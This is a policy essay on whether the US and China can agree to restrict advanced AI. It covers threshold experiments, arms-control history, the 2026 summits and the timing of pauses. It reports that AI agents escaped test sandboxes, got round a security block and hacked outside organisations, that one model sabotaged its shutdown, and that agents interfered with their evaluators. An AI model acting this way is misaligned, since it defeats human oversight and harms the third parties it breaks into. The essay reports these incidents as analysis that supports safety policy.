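The width of the range determines whether a selfish player should contribute. An expensive chip costs the player €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player. If the range is 20 chips wide, a chip is worth only €0.75, so the player does better to keep the money. A chip's worth equals its cost when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15 / 0.95).

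The students behaved much as this calculation predicts:

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 with certainty; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None with certainty; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

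The last column shows that trust depended closely on whether the players knew the threshold. Almost everyone kept their pledges when they knew it, but when they didn't, players used pledges to get others to contribute.

An earlier experiment by the same pair, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect. Groups cooperated as long as they knew where the threshold was. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement", because nobody gains by crossing the threshold.

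A warning partway through may help only if it is very precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six play a ten-round game in which each group had to pay enough to reach a threshold or face catastrophe. Some groups were first told only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then received a better estimate in round six. If the threshold had been $120, the average, 30% of groups with no warning would have avoided catastrophe, compared with 40% after a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 and 70% after one that narrowed it to $108–132. With only ten groups of each kind, even the largest difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the most precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety.

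Nobody can state the threshold for AI to within 10%, or probably even to within a factor of ten. Inspectors could check MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it doesn't mark a known point of disaster, and a government might well think it could go a little further. On a simple reading, the experiments suggest that an AI agreement based on fear alone would fail.

However, the same calculation shows that the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. For cooperation to pay when the threshold lies anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the catastrophe would have to cost each player at least €95 instead of €15. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone should therefore hold back under much greater uncertainty about the threshold than one that expects an expensive accident. So governments may not need to agree on where the danger starts if they agree that it is severe enough. The experiment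 didn't test losses as large as €95.

The game also differs from AI in that generous players could make up for a selfish one by buying more chips. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, restraint in one country can't compensate for recklessness in another. On the other hand, the students played for real only once and couldn't punish anyone, whereas members of a real treaty can punish each other. For dangers with an uncertain threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, because members who don't fear the catastrophe enough to comply will still comply for fear of each other.

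### Agreements after disasters

A disaster might lead states to accept a danger much faster than any scientific report would. Leaders and the public see the same danger at the same time, and each government can see that the others have noticed it. A disaster also embarrasses those who opposed restrictions. But an agreement will follow only if people blame the right cause and a workable treaty is within reach before their attention moves on.

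The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of states recognizing a danger and then restricting it. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link between their capitals and, with Britain, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. But the three countries had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, largely because of public alarm about fallout, and the Americans and British had proposed a partial ban two months before the crisis. The crisis probably made the leaders more willing to accept a text that already existed.

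The treaty didn't limit the missiles that had caused the crisis. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their nuclear forces but failed to agree, even though the crisis was recent. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the failure to poor monitoring. The similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later because satellites could by then count missile silos. Between the crisis and the mid-1980s, the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew about tenfold.

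Other disasters led to no new restrictions. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat until 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such work since 1975, still has no inspections. After Chernobyl, states agreed within months, but only to report nuclear accidents and cooperate on emergency assistance. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and governments still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. The pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025 doesn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

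Narrow escapes may have even less effect. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the Cold War's false alarms of imminent nuclear attack, caused by technical faults or human errors, made governments much more open to arms control. Officials kept some of these incidents secret for years, so those incidents could hardly have created a shared acceptance of the danger.

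The cause of an AI disaster could be disputed, as the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was. A government whose own system had caused the disaster would have a strong motive to blame hackers or a foreign power. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, some would conclude that AI was too dangerous to build, and others that they needed better AI for defence.

### Why willing states still fail to agree

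Two governments may fail to reach a deal even if both accept the danger and each knows that the other does. Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is so rare when states could save so much money by agreeing not to arm. They find it incomplete to say, as most explanations do, that each side fears the other will cheat, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors see everything.

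They attribute this to what inspections reveal. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how well it is defended, and the inspector's side could use that in an attack. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

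In their model, a state that arms in secret pays a cost k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it succeeds, it gains W compared with being caught and punished. The most the other side can offer for compliance is S, the value the two save by not arming or fighting. The other side withdraws the offer if cheating comes to light, either because the weapon appears or because monitors catch the attempt, which they do with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the state will comply if

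(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λW − k.

For example, with S = 2, W = 10 and k = 0.1, monitors must be able to catch at least 39% of secret arming attempts if arming has a 10% chance of success per period, and about 94% if the chance is 20%. If the arming state thinks that any inspection able to catch more than 60% would leave it open to attack, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. The faster a state can break out, the more it has to reveal, which makes a deal harder to reach for a technology that develops as quickly as AI.

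Coe and Vaynman illustrate the problem with Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam from assassination, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In the 1920s and 1930s, by contrast, the great powers could limit battleships because spies could see them under construction. They never limited armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain refused these, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

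States can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets by limiting what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty instead used limited inspections and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of other types. The argument also helps explain the Antarctic Treaty, since inspections in Antarctica pose little security risk when no country keeps many secrets there.

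The model leaves out weapons a state wouldn't build anyway, since nobody needs a deal to stop those. By that standard, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may hardly count as arms control, and its success is weak evidence of whether states could agree to limit something they want.

AI looks like a hard case for arms control. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" because military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. This might reduce the risk of war by mistake, but it wouldn't stop a civilian company from building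 superintelligence. Engineers are now developing a more direct answer, network taps and neutral data centres, which are meant to do for AI what the missile sensor did for the INF Treaty. If these fail, wider acceptance of the danger won't be enough to restrict AI.

### Proof that comes too late

Governments may not all be convinced of a danger until there is evidence that the catastrophe has begun. Chlorine over Antarctica rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than three times that with no visible effect on ozone. Once it passed about two parts per billion, the ozone collapsed each spring. Benedick recalls that the British scientists who found this ozone hole hesitated to publish because their findings seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had missed the hole because their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

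The world could withstand that delay because the damage built up over decades, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. States were also lucky to already have a treaty they could strengthen when the proof arrived. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may be unreliable and tend to arrive late, when states can do little except adapt.

AI could leave much less time. Gan uses an AI Futures Project example in which full-speed development takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, about half of that progress comes in the last three months, so the most striking evidence would appear near the end. The Montreal Protocol took 25 months from the first formal talks to entry into force. If governments were convinced of the danger at the start of the 18 months and moved at the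 same speed as they did for the Protocol, their treaty would take effect seven months after AI had surpassed human scientists.

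## How far Washington and Beijing accept the danger of advanced AI

By December 2026, the people building advanced AI in the United States sounded more worried about it than the US or Chinese government did. The heads of several leading companies had called for a slowdown. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times since May. They had agreed to discuss AI's risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit which AI systems anyone may train.

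### The companies ask for a brake

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Its model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Dawn (2026) reports that the company thought a pause by one developer would only change which developer was ahead. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers to agree, along with rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. Anthropic left those rules for later study, and treaty drafters have found them the hardest to write.

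In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of rival companies published on 28 July.

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, especially once AI does the research. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want to be able to pause later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's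 head of AI safety and alignment. They acknowledge that competition prevents any of their companies from slowing down alone.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI went further and called for slower frontier development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes the leaders' statements as new commitments, though a chief executive's public call is not binding. On 29 September the heads of the same three companies, along with those of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, joined Trump in signing a White House accord on "frontier responsibility".

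It is hard to tell from outside how sincerely the companies mean this. In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to hold back potentially dangerous AI even if rivals were close to matching it. But a developer that feared the race would act much like one that only wanted credit for caution, since both would keep building until the others stopped. The companies' reaction to the summer's accidents is better evidence, because they gave something up.

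### What the rogue agents changed

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own later that month, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

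Another case became public in September. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data was stopped by a security block, found its own way round it and entered the data portal of an Australian government health institute. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australians on 10 September, according to 中国网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the text of a Chinese state television programme.

The companies acted on these incidents first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. OpenAI also installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and triggers a pause if they can't resolve the alert in time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across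 the frontier".

The American government's toughest measures came earlier and had a different cause. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In early June, Trump issued an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing before release. Over the next two months, officials intervened in several releases. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

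The White House clearly takes seriously the danger that somebody will use AI to attack American computers. A government with that worry wants to stay ahead of its enemies and keep the best models away from them. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who leads the AI talks with China, reasoned this way in November when he said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

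A government that feared losing control of AI would have to worry about its own country's models too, and a lead over its rivals would not protect it. The escaped agents were evidence of this danger. American policy still mostly addresses the danger of a rival getting ahead, which gives the United States a reason to race.

### Voters and the new Congress

When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said the reverse. In a Future of Life Institute poll that autumn, 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That question is closer to the subject of a treaty, but the institute campaigns for a ban.

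In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polls China online and mostly reaches educated people in cities. People can also like AI products and still fear superintelligence. All three polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions in both countries.

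In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but they focused mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

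The election does less to help a treaty, because the president negotiates with China and Senate consent takes 67 votes, so Democrats would still need Republican support. A Democratic Congress could more easily fund verification research or hold hearings on the escaped agents. Some Democrats may also want to look tougher on China than the president. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the changed politics in Washington as one of the strains on the truce with Beijing.

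### What the summits produced

| Meeting in 2026 | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced talks between the two governments; Washington at first announced nothing similar |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | By the American account, humans must be involved in major military decisions |
| Miami, mid-December | Planned, at the G20 summit |

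The contrast in May comes from CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September both governments were willing to announce the same two results, but under different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses the name "AI Dialogue". On 29 September, Trump ordered American officials to use the new term for AI in general. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore covers AI of every kind and is not evidence that the two governments are discussing machines that outperform the best humans.

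The incident channel is also modest. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts to support it. Neither government has publicly explained which incidents would count. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

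A government may depend on its companies for the information it passes on. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the break-in, mostly because the company hadn't noticed it. A delay that long would use up nearly a quarter of the 12-month response window in Gan's main example.

The two governments have followed up, but slowly. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI talks in September, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). They had promised another exchange for November. When a reporter asked in October for the date and the level of the officials, a foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides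 to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would be useful practice for inspectors but would not limit anything.

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't list a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent nor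 Xinhua used that phrase, so the claim deserves little weight until a government confirms it.

Even on Bessent's account, the military agreement would not slow the race to superintelligence, because he said it had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

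Some supporters of the talks don't expect a treaty soon. Analysts told CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talking about safety gives Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This argument probably appeals to sceptics in Washington, but it is public and could make Beijing more wary of the talks.

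### Beijing's public position

Xi has been more willing than Trump to speak of AI as a danger. At the September summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Chinese officials combine this caution with complaints about exclusion. In September, the foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, but wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In November, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, responded that AI was the common property of all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive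 circles around it (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). A deal that began with two countries controlling everyone's chips would be hard to reconcile with that principle, though China might object less to an exclusive group that included it.

State television treated the danger seriously in October. 中国网 covers the escaped OpenAI agents and a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who says that the Soviet Union and the United States cooperated to prevent nuclear war despite their hostility, and that no country wants AI to take over. This is the basic argument that rivals can make a deal without trusting each other. However, all the accidents in the programme are American, so a Chinese viewer could conclude either that AI is dangerous or only that Americans are careless with it.

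According to a Chinese expert commentary on the May summit (Fudan University, 2026), the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI are promising, and the meeting helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic.

It is hard to know how much fear lies behind these statements. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would give up less under limits that applied equally to both. Xi may have spoken as he did because he fears losing control of AI, or only because he wants time to catch up. Opening Chinese data centres to inspectors would be much stronger evidence of fear, because China would have to give something up to do it.

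### A deal that leaves China second

Goldstein and Salib assume that each government will protect its own position, and ask what terms China could accept. They conclude that China will refuse any slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious way to throttle China, they say, is to cut off more of its chip supply.

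In the earlier example of a race, the winner ends up 10 points better off than under an equal ban and the loser 14 points worse off. If China has a 30% chance of winning, it expects to lose 6.8 points by racing (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 14), so it would rather race than accept a deal that fixed it in second place and left it 8 points worse off than an equal ban. If American pressure cut its chance of winning to 10%, it would expect to lose 11.6 points by racing and would accept the same deal.

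The same pressure also makes racing more attractive to the United States. The expected US gain from racing rises from 2.8 points at a 70% chance of winning to 7.6 at 90%. A president who cared only about winning would keep up the pressure and skip the deal. The threat can produce an agreement only if Washington fears the race enough to give up some of its advantage, and China believes that Washington would ease the pressure once a deal was signed.

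The threat may also weaken over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the NVIDIA H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. Every year they spend catching up would still reduce what the United States could threaten to withhold.

### The case against any deal

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject this kind of bargaining altogether. They consider it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and limit. In one day, the same model might help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with phishing emails and a biologist with a protein, and an inspector's inventory would look the same for each use.

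Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on an AI treaty. They think American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They compare the treaty to the limits on German arms after the First World War, which Germany violated while the other powers knew and did nothing. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

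Their point about China's relative position is a strong objection to Plan A, which would shrink the American lead in compute, and a weaker one to a freeze that kept the existing gap. But Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject a permanent gap.

The argument that nobody can inspect AI is less convincing. An inspector can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to write a legal brief or a phishing email, but most proposals would limit the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where the chips are. They cite a case in Singapore where prosecutors accused three men of lying about the destination of servers with restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. Leaks like these would weaken a treaty, but they would also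 weaken a blockade, which would have no help from Chinese authorities or from inspectors on Chinese soil.

Dodge and Hochberg do take loss of control seriously. They mention tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow one, and they call it incredibly important to control the spread of the most advanced AI. Yet they would have the United States build such systems as quickly as possible. If the models are dangerous to whoever builds them, denying them to China solves only half the problem. (A note at the end says that Claude largely wrote the section containing these arguments, with the authors' editing.)

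### Which belief is missing

For a deal, Washington and Beijing must each believe that AI is dangerous, that the other believes it too, and that inspectors could catch cheating. Employees at the AI companies already believe that AI is dangerous, and *Pacing the Frontier* is mostly a request for help in showing that inspections would work.

The most important gap today is that the White House does not see American AI as a danger. The United States is ahead, so it has little reason to accept limits unless it fears its own AI as well as China's, and Trump has publicly rejected that fear. As long as Trump rejects it, Xi would be rash to assume that Washington shares the concern Xi expresses. American officials, in turn, can dismiss Xi's concern as a tactic of the country that is behind.

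But a president can change his mind in a day, and another escape like July's with worse consequences, or the next election, might lead him to. Inspectors would still need equipment that doesn't exist yet, and even optimistic estimates put a first working system one to two years away. Washington and Beijing could start building it together now, while they still disagree about the danger. Each side's willingness to be inspected would show the other whether its fears are sincere.

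## Restricting early, restricting late, or agreeing on a trigger

Governments could sign a treaty on dangerous AI years before it stops anyone from training a model. At least three dates matter: when the parties commit, when inspectors can check compliance, and when developers have to stop. Most of the disagreement about timing is over the last date.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want states first to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand, and to use it later, once there is enough political will. Both work at MIRI and favour an eventual halt, but they argue that humanity should be able to stop AI development whether or not it has decided to. People who disagree with them about the danger can accept that, though it is harder to agree on when to use the switch.

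### Stopping while training needs large clusters

MIRI would halt dangerous AI development as soon as the parties can agree. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so a limit set just below the expected danger level may turn out to be too high. Limits are also easier to verify while dangerous training needs thousands of chips, and better algorithms reduce that number every year. States probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet, but they may build them once they see how superintelligence would affect the balance of power.

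Waiting would also give inspectors more to watch. If someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, a limit on training comes too late to stop it. Inspectors would then have to control inference as well, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. A model that could do AI research would pose a similar problem, because it could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

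This argument was stronger when MIRI made it in November 2025. By the following summer, Anthropic's models could already find long-hidden security flaws and were writing most of the company's code. An agreement signed now might need some controls on inference from the start. MIRI would take that as a reason to hurry, but it also means some of the advantage of acting early is already gone.

Scher and colleagues don't think states should wait for AI that can do alignment research. Early human-level AIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them risks the catastrophe the research is meant to prevent. Developers would also need good reason to trust the AIs' work, or a way to get useful work out of AIs they didn't trust. The paper says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

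The case for restricting early therefore holds only if the danger may be close and waiting won't improve safety research enough to make up for harder enforcement. It would be weaker if evaluators correctly predicted the abilities of several generations of models before anyone trained them, because states could then set the limit nearer to the danger with more confidence. It would also be weaker if the compute needed for a given capability stopped falling, since inspectors would lose much less by waiting. And if alignment methods that worked on small models kept failing on larger ones, the years gained by stopping early would be less useful.

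### Stopping close to the danger

One of Plan A's authors argues that what researchers do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. If the world had paused before the invention of the transformer, researchers might have spent years on safety methods for systems that nobody went on to build. In a later pause they could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and very large numbers of AIs could help them.

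The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50% with ten years of crude compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are guesses, and the author helped write Plan A, but they still make a decent case for the crude caps. If a botched attempt at Plan A were no better than no slowdown, the caps would be the better choice unless governments had more than a 40% chance of carrying out the plan well (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 20 = 50).

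Bostrom reaches a similar preference for a late pause by a different route. In the simplest model with a choice of date, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch of superintelligence raises that to 1,400 years, and a failed one kills everybody. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

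t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] years.

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
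|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety work progresses quickly. If safety work makes almost no progress, waiting is worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high. In the model, even a very dangerous launch can be worthwhile. In the column where risk falls by 10% a year, every delay ends with a launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone.

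Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. Before anyone has a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term Bostrom leaves loosely defined), researchers can study only its predecessors. Once the system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Bostrom's motto for the resulting policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of this model, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years, starting when the system is ready. Sometimes it is even worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

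A pause also uses up political support. If governments stop too early and nothing seems to come of it, Bostrom expects people to decide that the pause was pointless and to be less willing to stop when it would help. That is plausible. The ozone treaty's weak early limits did lead to much stricter ones, but governments had proof of damage by the time they tightened the limits, and a successful early pause on AI might never produce such proof.

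The paper counts only people alive today. In an introductory note, Bostrom stresses that it omits other important factors and leaves an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for later. Bostrom also told a reader that the paper's stance was not an all-things-considered view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the support for a late pause survives this criticism, because someone who cares about future generations should also want researchers to use the windfall, but would pause for longer.

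The bigger weakness is that a late pause has to start at the right time. Somebody must recognise that the system is close to dangerous, the developers must be able to stop, and the AIs that help with the research must be trustworthy enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training after their agents misbehaved in 2026, which is a little evidence that developers can stop. But those pauses lasted only weeks, and each company chose its own. If capable models hid their abilities from evaluators or gave researchers subtly bad advice, the argument for relying on them would be much weaker.

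The most productive phase in Bostrom's model lasts only weeks or months, so governments that began negotiating when it started would miss it. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Negotiators would need to have settled the terms and engineers to have prepared the inspections beforehand, so even those who want to restrict AI late have good reason to seek an agreement early.

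### Treaties that wait for a signal

Under a conditional treaty, the parties sign now, and the restrictions begin when an agreed trigger occurs rather than on a fixed date.

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a conditional treaty in late 2024, in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would set that threshold. A developer could continue with a more general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. One reader complained that the proposal left the institutes to work out the crucial detail, and its author agreed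 that others would have to settle when to pause.

The example figure of 0.002% a year is equivalent to an average of one loss of control in 50,000 years. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the risk is no higher than this, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control, added up across independent systems. Engineers can estimate a reactor's accident risk from what they know about its parts, but nobody understands a large AI model well enough to do the same.

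*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turns the idea into a list of provisions. The safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as needed. They or other public bodies would evaluate each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, from misuse or from loss of control, the government concerned would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models.

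Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and that development must pause if they determine that it does. These rules would conflict if an institute couldn't tell either way, because the first would stop the model and the second would let it continue. Evaluators will often be in that position, so the treaty would have to specify which rule applies.

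An agreement on a trigger would also need to say whose institute decides when it has been met. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so they would have to accept each other's results. In practice, American and Chinese officials would each judge their own country's models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

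Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would have the restrictions start earlier. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the two countries should negotiate when to brake instead of how fast AI may develop. They would agree on early warning signs, such as:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
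- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of compute
- practices that leave humans less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

If these signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before AI reached that capability. Wagman doesn't think independent evaluators inside AI companies would be enough, because they can't show the Chinese government what an American laboratory is doing in secret, or show the US government what a Chinese one is doing. The agreement would also have to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying was the better strategy.

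Early signs give governments time to act, but they are easier to dispute. By Wagman's own account, in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, and AI was already speeding up AI development. On a loose reading, two of these signs had therefore appeared by September 2026.

### Two governments that disagree

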